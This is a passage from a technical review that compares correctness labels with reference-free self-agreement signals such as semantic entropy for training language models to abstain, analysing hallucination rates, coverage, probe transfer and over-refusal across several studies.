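| Setting | Correctness labels | String entropy | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | Semantic entropy, 70B | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
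| Sentences, in-domain | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, in-domain | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.467 |
| Sentences, out-of-domain | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, out-of-domain | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.525 |

Semantic entropy with the 70B judge beats correctness labels in all four settings. It also has the lower AED in 33 of 36 comparisons, counting each pair of training and test datasets separately for each answer style.

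With DeBERTa as the judge, semantic entropy does about as well on short answers but worse on sentences. Its AED on in-domain sentences is 0.411, compared with 0.399 for correctness labels, and it has the higher AED in 10 of the 18 comparisons on sentences. A developer who wants to replace reference answers with semantic entropy may therefore need a strong model to group the answers, at least when they are full sentences. For the correctness labels, Tjandra and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model they were training, to compare answers with the reference answers. Some of the advantage of semantic entropy with a strong judge may therefore come from the judge.

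Correctness labels were also a weak baseline in this experiment. In three of the four settings, training on them gave a worse AED than leaving the base model alone. Tjandra and colleagues acknowledge that the base model sometimes beats all the tuned models. This happens on TriviaQA when answers must be in sentences and the tuned models were trained on questions from a single other dataset. The base model gets about 81% of the TriviaQA questions right in that setting, so refusals can prevent few errors and may replace many right answers. The researchers suspect that 2,000 training questions and a small LoRA module were too little, and they note that the tuned models could not fit even their training data exactly.

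### What the advertised gains compare

Tjandra and colleagues found reductions in AED of up to 30.1% for long answers and 8.7% for short ones, though their introduction calls these reductions in hallucination rates. The two figures come from comparisons with different methods. The next table shows how much semantic entropy with the 70B judge reduces AED relative to each alternative.

| Setting | Than correctness labels | Than string entropy | Than the base model |
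|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in-domain | 8.8% | 30.1% | 4.2% |
| Short answers, in-domain | 8.7% | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Sentences, out-of-domain | 7.3% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Short answers, out-of-domain | 6.9% | 2.5% | 9.9% |

The 30.1% gain is over string entropy, which also needs no reference answers, so it doesn't measure what a developer loses by doing without them. The gain over correctness labels is about 9% in-domain and 7% out-of-domain for both styles of answer.

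String entropy does badly on sentences because it counts each new wording as a new answer, so even at the highest threshold it can label a fact the model knows well as "refuse". The effect was worst on biomedical questions. The model trained on string entropy from BioASQ sentences had an AED of 0.654 on BioASQ, compared with 0.354 for the base model. A model that refuses everything has an AED of 0.71, so the trained model must have refused most of the questions. The large gain is good evidence for grouping answers by meaning, but it doesn't help much in choosing between self-agreement and reference answers.

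Converting AED into a hallucination rate requires knowing the coverage. A model with an AED of 0.364 could answer 92% of the questions and get 35% of those wrong, or answer 62% and get 20% of those wrong. A user who cares about false answers would much prefer the second model. The tables in the paper contain only AED, so they don't show whether semantic entropy labels led to a smaller share of wrong answers than correctness labels did.

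### Nine thresholds against none

Tjandra and colleagues gave the three entropy methods an advantage by using the best of nine thresholds for each, since correctness labels have no threshold to tune in this design. The researchers then trained each version three times with different random seeds.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same 500 labelled validation questions that they used for the in-domain scores. The best of nine results is usually partly due to luck, so the entropy methods look a little better than they would on new questions. The out-of-domain scores don't have this problem, and semantic entropy keeps most of its lead there.

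The threshold also controls how often a model learns to refuse. With nine thresholds to choose from, researchers can tune an entropy method to the refusal rate that scores best on AED. Correctness labels mark "refuse" on every question the base model gets wrong, however many there are. If this difference matters, correctness labels should do worst when the training questions are hard, because the training data then contains the most refusals.

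The out-of-domain results fit that prediction. In the table below, "wrong" is the share of validation questions the base model gets wrong, which equals its AED, assuming it answers every question. "Lead" is the AED of correctness labels minus the AED of semantic entropy with the 70B judge, averaged over the three datasets the model did not train on.

| Training dataset | Sentences: wrong | Sentences: lead | Short answers: wrong | Short answers: lead |
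|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | −0.005 | 25% | 0.021 |
| BioASQ | 35% | 0.004 | 41% | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 43% | 0.052 | 56% | 0.063 |
| SQuAD | 59% | 0.082 | 71% | 0.075 |

With sentences, the two kinds of labels give almost the same results after training on TriviaQA or BioASQ. Nearly all of the lead comes from models trained on the two harder datasets.

Models trained on SQuAD sentences and tested on TriviaQA probably refuse some questions they could have answered. The base model gets about 81% of the TriviaQA questions right. The model trained on correctness labels has an AED of 0.293, so if it gives no more wrong answers than the base model, it gets only 59% to 63% right. The model trained on semantic entropy labels has an AED of 0.223, which implies 68% to 75% under the same assumption. Both get fewer questions right than the base model, and the drop is larger with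 correctness labels. A developer could see this as a weakness of correctness labels, since they teach too much refusal when the training questions are harder than the ones users ask, though a threshold might fix it.

Tjandra and colleagues could easily have given the correctness labels an adjustable threshold, like the one for the entropy labels. They already had ten samples for each question, so they could have counted how many were right and tried several cut-offs, much as Yang and colleagues had done in *Alignment for Honesty*.

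Chance also affects some of the comparisons on short answers. Across the three runs with correctness labels, the standard deviation of the in-domain AED was 0.059 on TriviaQA and 0.080 on the three datasets combined. Semantic entropy led by 0.064 on TriviaQA and by 0.039 on the combined data, which is about half the standard deviation there.

### Results at every threshold

Tjandra and colleagues also compared the methods without picking the best threshold. They took the models trained on single datasets at all nine thresholds, tested them out of domain, and plotted their average numbers of right and wrong answers. If one method gives more right answers than the others for any given number of wrong ones, its points form a frontier, and its advantage can't come just from how often it refuses.

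Semantic entropy with the 70B judge formed such a frontier on sentences. This is the study's best evidence for reference-free labels, but the researchers say they would like to repeat the run at each threshold to make the plots more reliable. Correctness labels also have no threshold, so they supply only one point to compare with the curve, and the plot cannot show how they would do at other levels of refusal.

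On short answers, no method formed a frontier. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that short answers vary less in wording, so the better methods have less to improve on. That would explain why string entropy and the DeBERTa judge catch up with the 70B judge, but not why all three have a better AED than correctness labels on short answers. All three measure self-agreement and had a tuned threshold, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two features.

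### Why self-agreement might be the better teacher

Tjandra and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy is a clearer signal for reducing hallucinations than correctness. They think it more sharply separates what the model is certain of from what it isn't, which makes the distinction easier to learn and to apply to new questions. They also mention that reference answers can contain mistakes, and cite evidence that language models may already compute something like semantic entropy internally. If so, the training only has to connect that signal to the words "I don't know the answer".

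This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would measure how well each tuned model predicts its own kind of label on new questions. A simpler explanation might be that the benefit comes from using ten samples, not from leaving out the reference answers. A correctness label based on one answer depends partly on luck, and averaging over ten samples removes much of that luck, even if the label is the share of samples that match the reference answer.

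The evidence that semantic entropy has an advantage also comes from only one base model, and Tjandra and colleagues leave other models to future work. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label at matched coverage. Asaria and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, using token probability instead of self-agreement, and detected no difference on any of six models.

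## Do the two kinds of label still differ when both models answer equally often?

Asaria and colleagues trained six open models on each kind of label: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The training and test sets each had 300 questions from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, which contains short questions about people, places and works ranging from famous to obscure. No entity appeared in both the training and test sets, so a model could not improve its test score by memorising facts during training.

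Asaria and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label in the same way. They used LoRA, with the model's own greedy answers as targets and "I'm not sure" for refusals. They set the correctness labels by comparing each greedy answer with the reference answer and its listed variants. They based the reference-free labels on average token probability, with a threshold for each model that roughly matched its coverage to that of the correctness-trained one. They graded the test answers with Gemma 2 27B, which is from neither of the trained models' families.

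| Model | Hallucination rate, untrained | With correctness labels | With reference-free labels | Coverage with reference-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

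Both kinds of label cut the hallucination rate by more than 40% on all six models. The rate with reference-free labels was 1.5 to 4 points lower on five models and 1.5 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap on every model, and Asaria and colleagues report no detectable difference.

Two controls show that the refusals, not the extra training, lowered the hallucination rate. When Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own answers to all the questions, with no refusals, its hallucination rate stayed within about four points of where it started. In the second control, they trained the models to keep answering the low-confidence questions and gave those questions more weight. These models still answered nearly everything and hallucinated as much as before. Asaria and colleagues take this as evidence that their method improves calibration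 rather than memorisation. The evidence is weak, partly because they ran this control on only 250 questions, scored by string matching, and partly because memorised answers could hardly have helped on a test that shared no entities with the training set.

### What token probability leaves open

Average token probability separated the untrained models' right answers from their wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.73 to 0.86), but it is only a proxy for self-agreement.

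Labels from sampled answers might have done better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues filtered the answers of untrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either semantic entropy, which is computed from sampled answers, or average token probability. Both filters refused the same number of questions. On average, 85% of the refusals replaced wrong answers when the filter used semantic entropy, compared with 59% when it used average token probability. However, these models reasoned in writing before they answered. Such a model has often settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the probability of the last few words may be a poor measure of how uncertain it was at the start. The models in the experiment by Asaria and colleagues gave short answers directly, so the gap could be smaller there.

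### The right answers lost

Multiplying coverage by the share of answers that are right gives the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The next table shows this share for the models trained on reference-free labels. The untrained models are assumed to have answered every question.

| Model | Right before training | Right after | Wrong after | Share of right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
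| Llama-3.2-1B | 29% | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 23% | 5% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 6% | 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 16% | 3% | 37% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost over two fifths of its right answers, and Qwen3-4B lost nearly four fifths. Most of this loss comes from low coverage, not from poor choices about what to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B could answer 55.5% of the questions correctly before training, so at 38% coverage it would have lost 17.5 points even with a perfect choice of refusals, compared with the 23.7 it actually lost. Qwen3-4B would have lost 25 points with a perfect choice and actually lost about 27.

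Answering fewer questions can still be worthwhile. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Llama-3.1-8B's score rises from 11 points per 100 questions to about 26, and Qwen3-4B's from −32 to about 6. But a model that refuses 91 questions in 100 has few practical uses, and the experiment compares the two kinds of label only when the models are this cautious. The correctness labels caused this caution by marking every wrongly answered question "refuse", and Asaria and colleagues tuned the other models to answer about as often. A developer who trained only on reference-free labels could have chosen to have the model answer more questions, and the comparison might have a different result there.

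Two other figures in the paper cannot describe these models at the coverage used in the comparison. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers given with high confidence, but five of the six models answered less than 36% of the questions in total, and Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to about 6%. Asaria and colleagues also report about seven useful refusals for every one that withheld a right answer, but the ratios calculated from the table are between 1.6 and 4. Both figures presumably come from a looser threshold, at which the models answered many more questions.

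### How close was the match?

Asaria and colleagues report the coverage of the models trained on correctness labels only as a range, from about 15% to 50%. With reference-free labels, coverage ranged from 8% to 38%. The two smaller Qwen3 models trained on reference-free labels, at 8% and 9%, therefore answered at most about 60% as many questions as their correctness-trained counterparts. The correctness-trained model with the highest coverage exceeded its reference-free counterpart by at least 12 percentage points.

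The researchers call the remaining gaps in answer rate small and acknowledge that, if anything, they favour the reference-free method. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap could account for the whole difference between the two models. If the correctness-trained model answered 15% of the test, it gave 105 answers, about 72 right and 33 wrong. The reference-free model gave 56 answers, about 40 right and 16 wrong. To do as well at 105 answers, it could get at most 17 of its next 49 answers wrong (35%). It might manage this, but nobody has checked. The untrained model got 76% of all questions wrong, and the extra 49 would be questions on which the reference-free model was less confident than on the 56 it answered.

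The correctness labels were also at a disadvantage because they came from string matching, while a judge model scored the test. String matching sometimes rejects a right answer in an unexpected wording, so the correctness-trained models learned to refuse some questions whose answers the judge would have marked right. Asaria and colleagues suggest training on judge-made labels as a stronger baseline.

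### Parity is not equivalence

When a test detects no difference, there may be none, or the sample may have been too small to show it. At 38% coverage, Llama-3.1-8B answered only about 266 of the 700 test questions, so its 16.4% hallucination rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 21%. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 56, so its 28.6% rate has an interval of about 17% to 40%.

The difference between the two models is even more uncertain. If both versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave 266 answers and their mistakes were independent, the reference-free labels could plausibly have lowered the hallucination rate by 5 points or raised it by 8, which would mean about 50% more hallucinations. The models answered many of the same questions, so pairing their answers would probably narrow this range. Checking whether the two intervals overlap can also miss a difference, because intervals can overlap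 slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant.

To show that two models are equivalent, researchers choose a margin in advance, such as five points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside it. This takes far more data. With hallucination rates near 16% and coverage of 38%, a test would need about 2,400 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal models are within five points of each other, again treating their mistakes as independent. A three-point margin would require about 6,700 questions.

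Asaria and colleagues trained each version of each model once, so their intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. More test questions would not remove that variation, which can be large enough to reverse a result. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a model three times each, and in all three of their planned comparisons, which version did better depended on the run. The results for five of the six models lean the same way, but six tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

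Asaria and colleagues describe the result as parity, meaning that they detected no difference, and name a formal equivalence test at exactly equal coverage as the next step. Their experiment makes it unlikely that correctness labels are much better than token probability in this setting, at least for the larger Llama models. A difference of several points in either direction is still possible.

### Sampled agreement at the same coverage

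Yue and Vance (2026) tested self-agreement in a newer experiment with repeated training runs, reported in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 750 questions from each of TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions with reinforcement learning, so the labels determined rewards instead of target texts. In one version, a model earned 1 for an answer that matched the reference answer, 0 for any other answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". In the other, they took 32 samples from the model before training. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer replaced the reference answer. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

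Both versions received scores from 0 to 100 under the same reward, which uses the true answers. The reward is the penalty rule in which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, rescaled so that a model that refuses every question gets 50. On PopQA, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same coverage (the share of questions they answered).

| PopQA test questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
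|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reference answers | 52% | 10% | 38% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own majority | 52% | 10% | 38% | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reference answers | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own majority | 73% | 7% | 20% | 82.9 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the two versions perform almost identically, each with a hallucination rate of about 16% at 62% coverage. Llama-3.1-8B refused twice as often when trained on labels from its own majority answers as when trained on labels from reference answers, and it gave 6 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

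Over all six combinations of model and dataset, the models trained on their own majority scored 0.2 points lower than those trained on reference answers, with a 95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher. This comes much closer to showing equivalence than the result of Asaria and colleagues. Yue and Vance had expected a gap of no more than 2.5 points in every combination, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.4 points lower on TriviaQA when trained on its own majority. It answered 88% of the questions there and got 28 in every 100 wrong, because 20 agreeing samples were too few to make its answers reliable. If the six combinations are treated as a sample of the models and datasets a developer might use, the interval widens to between 2.3 points lower and 1.9 higher.

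The average also leaves out four runs of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions in which the model, trained on labels from reference answers, learned to refuse every question. Counting them would put the self-agreement version 0.4 points ahead.

Yue and Vance also compared each trained model with the untrained model at the same coverage, by making the untrained model refuse the same number of questions, starting with those on which its 32 samples agreed least. On average, the models trained on reference answers scored 0.8 points below the untrained model, and those trained on their own majority answers scored 1.4 points below it. Reference answers therefore led by 0.6 points at equal coverage. About 0.4 points of that lead came from answers that changed during training, and only about 0.2 came from better choices of what to refuse, which is what the labels are meant to teach.

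### Filters compared at equal coverage

Neither version beat filtering by self-agreement, which needs no refusal training but requires 32 samples for each user question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a larger gap for supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with R-Tuning, which uses correctness labels, hallucinated on 29.0% of the questions they answered, averaged over three base models and three datasets. The untrained models, filtered by semantic entropy to answer the same share of questions, averaged 23.6% and did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This gap combines the effect of the label with the effect of fine-tuning, because R-Tuning also changes the models' answers.

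Comparing two filters on the same answers avoids the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on correctness labels to predict, from a model's internal state, whether its answer was right. They compared it with semantic entropy at five sets of matched coverages. Before the models were trained further, semantic entropy had the lower average hallucination rate every time, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. After the models were trained for accuracy, which requires reference answers, the classifier had the lower rate by 1.1 to 3.0 points. This training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, and a classifier fitted afterwards could adapt to the change.

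Correctness labels did clearly better in the experiment by Terven and colleagues, where the reference-free signal was Qwen3-14B's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true. They compared a filter based on this estimate with one trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Both filters used 500 further labelled questions to calibrate their probabilities. At a 65% confidence threshold, the filters accepted almost the same share of TriviaQA answers, 40% and about 41%. Of the accepted answers, 23.0% were wrong with the model's own estimate and 16.2% with the trained filter. The model's estimate was also worse at ranking answers, placing a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the trained filter.

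## Which kind of label carries over better to new kinds of question?

Users often ask questions unlike those in the training data. A model trained on trivia questions to know when to refuse may later be asked about medicine, so the choice of label also depends on how well the training carries over.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that training on self-agreement should carry over better. How much a model's answers agree is a property of the model, so its internal state probably contains information about it. A correctness label also depends on facts outside the model and on reference answers that may contain mistakes. If a model is completely confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its internal state may look the same as when it is right. Training on correctness labels can still work on the training questions by relying on other patterns, such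 as the model usually being right about capitals and wrong about birth dates, but those patterns may not hold for new questions.

But a label that is easier to learn isn't always more useful. Self-agreement labels help only where a model's answers disagree more when it is wrong, and the strength of that link varies by subject. Phillips and colleagues used semantic entropy, measured directly from ten samples, to separate the right and wrong answers of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.70 on a set of medical questions. A model could therefore predict its own disagreement perfectly on medical questions and still be worse at choosing which ones to refuse than it is on trivia.

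### Probes trained on entropy and on correctness

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. These are the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Kossen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the same datasets. They trained entropy probes to predict whether the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers was high or low, and correctness probes, which the paper calls accuracy probes, to predict whether the model's answer was right. They then tested how well each kind could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

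Each probe was trained on one of four datasets (TriviaQA, BioASQ, Natural Questions or SQuAD) and tested on all four. The table gives the AUROC of the entropy probes minus that of the correctness probes, multiplied by 100, with standard errors. A positive number means the entropy probes did better.

| Model | Answers | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
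| Phi-3-3.8B | Short | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Sentences | −1.9 ± 7.5 | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Sentences | −2.0 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

Neither kind of probe leads consistently in domain. Out of domain, the entropy probes lead in every row, by about 8 to 11 points on short answers and 2 to 6 on sentences.

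Two further results support the argument that self-agreement is a property of the model. On familiar questions, the probes predicted semantic entropy better than they predicted correctness, which suggests that hidden states contain more information about entropy. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B each TriviaQA question with a passage containing the answer, the model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had been trained only on questions without passages.

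Entropy probes can also take shortcuts. Many BioASQ questions ask for a yes or a no, which leaves little room for different answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that a probe can predict Llama-2-7B's entropy on this dataset just by recognising such questions. The entropy probes had a particularly large lead out of domain on BioASQ, and the format of the questions may account for some of that lead.

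Noise in the correctness labels could be another reason for the lead. For short answers, the researchers set these labels by counting the words each answer shared with the reference answer. For sentence-length answers, they asked GPT-4 to compare the two, which is probably more reliable. For Llama-2-70B, the lead was 7.9 points with the first method and 2.2 with the second. The lead would be expected to shrink if noisy labels had made the correctness probes less accurate, but answer length and the number of training questions also changed.

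The choice of layer is a less likely explanation. The researchers chose each kind of probe's layers by in-domain score. In three of the six rows (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B), the entropy probes used the last layers and the correctness probes used layers nearer the middle. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes on middle layers generalise better to new data than probes on the last layer, so this difference should have favoured the correctness probes.

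All of these probes are detectors, and the experiment did not train any model to refuse. A probe's AUROC would stay the same if its risk scores for a new dataset were all much higher but in the same order. A refusal-tuned model that overestimated risk in this way would refuse nearly every question. The experiment is good evidence that self-agreement carries over more easily as a way of ranking questions, but it can't show where a tuned model would set its threshold for refusing.

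### Later studies of probes

Correctness probes have lost a lot of accuracy on new data in several later studies. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Probes on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.87 in domain and 0.62 out of domain. (The main text once gives 0.74 for the second figure, but it also reports an average loss of 0.30, which fits the lower one much better.)

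The researchers used the same correctness labels to train other probes on how widely each of the model's attention heads spread its attention. Attention heads are the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. These probes also scored 0.87 in domain, but fell only to 0.74 out of domain. Averaging the spread over all the heads, with no training, gave 0.74 too, so the correctness labels added nothing on new datasets. This partly supports the argument from 2024, because a signal from inside the model carried over and the patterns learned from reference answers did not. But the spread of attention is not self-agreement, and Ostmeier and colleagues leave training on semantic entropy labels to future work.

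In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop. They trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on datasets of science, common sense and fact-checking. Across eight models, AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, but its average across the new datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. For the five instruction-tuned models, training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the out-of-domain AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91. The datasets therefore shared a correctness signal, but training a probe on only one of them didn't isolate it.

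Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer in *DRIFT*. They trained a small neural network on correctness labels, using a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B as input, and tested how well it transferred between TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when the input covered only the question, and mostly between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also covered the answer. GPT-4o set the labels, and the detector was far larger than a logistic regression. These results show that training on correctness labels does not always lead to poor transfer.

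Entropy probes have also done worse in some newer tests. Phillips and colleagues trained entropy probes and correctness probes on the same questions, and the correctness probe had the higher AUROC in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Correctness probes averaged 0.80 against 0.75 for entropy probes on TriviaQA and 0.66 against 0.61 on medical questions, and both averaged 0.72 on BioASQ. These tests were all in-domain, so they don't contradict the entropy probes' out-of-domain lead from 2024. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that entropy probes were close to chance on all its datasets, while two other methods that read hidden states, DRIFT and SAPLMA, consistently beat chance on two of them.

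Some tests, however, put entropy probes at a disadvantage. Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained on entropy failed, but they supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question instead of using the model's own answers. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a question, so it gives little help in choosing between two answers to the same question. A model learning when to refuse instead has to decide whether its own answer is likely to be right.

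### Refusal-tuned models on new datasets

An and Xu tested this more directly by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to say "I don't know" using R-Tuning (correctness labels), R-Tuning-U (string entropy) and SE-Tuning (semantic entropy), as baselines for their own reinforcement-learning method. They trained only on questions from ParaRel and tested out of domain on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

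The table shows F1_rel, which combines the F1 scores for answering and refusing. The number in brackets is accuracy, the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly. Both are averages over three training runs.

| Model and method | ParaRel (in-domain) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before tuning | (48.8) | (68.4) | (37.1) | (65.3) |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 79.0 (40.5) | 49.5 (26.3) | 43.5 (10.8) | 39.5 (14.6) |
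| Llama, R-Tuning-U | 75.2 (40.5) | 47.3 (20.4) | 44.5 (10.3) | 49.8 (28.0) |
| Llama, SE-Tuning | 76.6 (45.9) | 47.7 (24.0) | 40.0 (9.4) | 31.0 (9.2) |
| Qwen, before tuning | (44.1) | (51.7) | (27.6) | (68.8) |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 82.7 (31.8) | 54.4 (15.1) | 38.7 (4.5) | 48.3 (19.9) |
| Qwen, R-Tuning-U | 70.1 (21.3) | 51.0 (13.6) | 46.7 (6.3) | 47.8 (20.4) |
| Qwen, SE-Tuning | 76.5 (28.0) | 45.4 (10.7) | 47.2 (6.7) | 54.0 (34.5) |

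In domain, correctness labels have the highest F1_rel on both models. Out of domain, the order changes with the dataset and the model. Correctness labels lead on TriviaQA for both models, while one of the two entropy methods leads on Natural Questions and SciQ. Semantic entropy beats correctness labels in two of the six out-of-domain tests, both with Qwen, and loses the other four. The averages over all six tests are close, at 47.9 for string entropy, 45.7 for correctness labels and 44.2 for semantic entropy.

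Correctness labels lose the most F1_rel between the in-domain and out-of-domain tests, about 35 points on average, compared with 32 for semantic entropy and 25 for string entropy. They lose more mainly because they start higher, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean they carry over less well. A developer should care more about the final score than about the size of the drop.

### Over-refusal on unfamiliar questions

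All three kinds of training sharply reduced the number of correct answers on SciQ, and this matters more than the choice of label. Llama answered 65.3% of the questions correctly before tuning, but only 14.6% after training on correctness labels and 9.2% after training on semantic entropy. Qwen trained on semantic entropy had the best result, but even it gave only half as many correct answers as before.

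Some of the right answers lost after tuning could have become wrong answers instead of refusals. An and Xu report over-refusal only for SE-Tuning, but their scores imply it for the other two methods too. If the tuned models got right only questions they had also got right before tuning, at least 70% of the lost right answers became refusals in every out-of-domain result.

The models also did not choose their refusals well. A model that refused every question would have perfect recall for refusing, and its precision would equal the share of questions that the base model got wrong. The next table compares the F1 score of such a model with the trained models' F1 scores for refusing.

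| Test | Refusing everything | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | SE-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ParaRel | 67.7 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 48.0 | 51.5 | 53.2 | 50.7 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 77.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama, SciQ | 51.5 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Qwen, ParaRel | 71.7 | 86.4 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.1 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
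| Qwen, SciQ | 47.6 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 52.7 |

Every tuned model beats the rule by at least 7 points on in-domain questions. On out-of-domain questions, none beats it by more than 6.3 points, and Llama scores below it on both Natural Questions and SciQ with all three kinds of label. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tuned models, because the score ignores the right answers they gave.

The differences in F1_rel may reflect how often each model refused more than which questions it refused. In five of the six out-of-domain tests, the version with the highest F1_rel also gave the most right answers. An and Xu did not compare the versions at matched coverage, so a label could have come first simply because its model refused less often on that dataset.

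Prompting alone sometimes did better than fine-tuning. The original Llama received the same prompt as the tuned models, with six examples and permission to say "I don't know". It scored 53.0 on Natural Questions and 54.5 on SciQ, higher than any of the three tuned versions. Qwen gained less from this prompt and scored only 24.5 on SciQ, because it rarely refused.

### Why the refusal experiments may disagree

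In Tjandra and colleagues' 2024 experiment, semantic entropy labels with a 70B judge led to an AED about 7% lower out of domain than correctness labels did. An and Xu found no such consistent advantage. The base model can't explain the difference, because both studies used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both also tested on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain it either. F1_rel may favour correctness labels, but we can also calculate AED for the newer models by estimating the number of wrong answers from the F1 scores. Correctness labels and semantic entropy then rank in the same order as before in all six out-of-domain tests. By AED, every tuned version is also worse than its base model in five of the six tests, while the 2024 models trained on semantic entropy with the 70B judge were on average slightly better than their base models. The newer training itself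 therefore seems to have carried over less well.

The training questions are the most obvious possible cause of the over-refusal. ParaRel began as a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences about a limited number of relations, such as a person's citizenship, and its questions follow templates. A model can do well on them by learning which relations it tends to get wrong. It might also learn to answer only when a question resembles a template it usually gets right, and so refuse most questions in any other style. Tjandra and colleagues trained on more varied questions, many of them written by people. An and Xu also used 15,000 training questions, compared with 2,000 per dataset in the earlier experiment, which could have made their models more dependent on one style. This explanation fits the over-refusal with all three kinds of label, but nobody has tested it by changing only the training questions.

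The choice of judge for grouping the answers probably matters less. An and Xu used a DeBERTa model instead of the 70B judge, but they asked for brief answers, and the two judges gave similar results on short answers in the earlier experiment.

The threshold could matter more. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds and kept the best, whereas An and Xu don't report which threshold they used for SE-Tuning or how they chose it. If it was too low, it would have put too many refusals in the training data. That would not explain the over-refusal with correctness labels, which don't use a threshold in this design.

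An and Xu's filter may also have affected the labels. Before training, they removed questions with semantic entropy below 1, because those questions made their reinforcement learning less effective. They don't make clear whether all the fine-tuned baselines used the filtered questions. If the baselines did, their training data contained no questions on which the samples nearly all agreed. A model trained on correctness labels would then have seen mostly questions it got wrong, and one trained on semantic entropy would have seen few clear examples of when to answer.

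The studies also used different target texts. An and Xu used the reference answer as the target for every "answer" question, while Tjandra and colleagues used the model's own answer. Using the reference answer changes little with correctness labels, because the model already gets those questions right. With semantic entropy labels, it teaches the model a new fact whenever its samples had agreed on a wrong answer. An and Xu's SE-Tuning results therefore show how well labels from self-agreement carry over when reference answers are available for the targets. A version without any reference answers might do better or worse.

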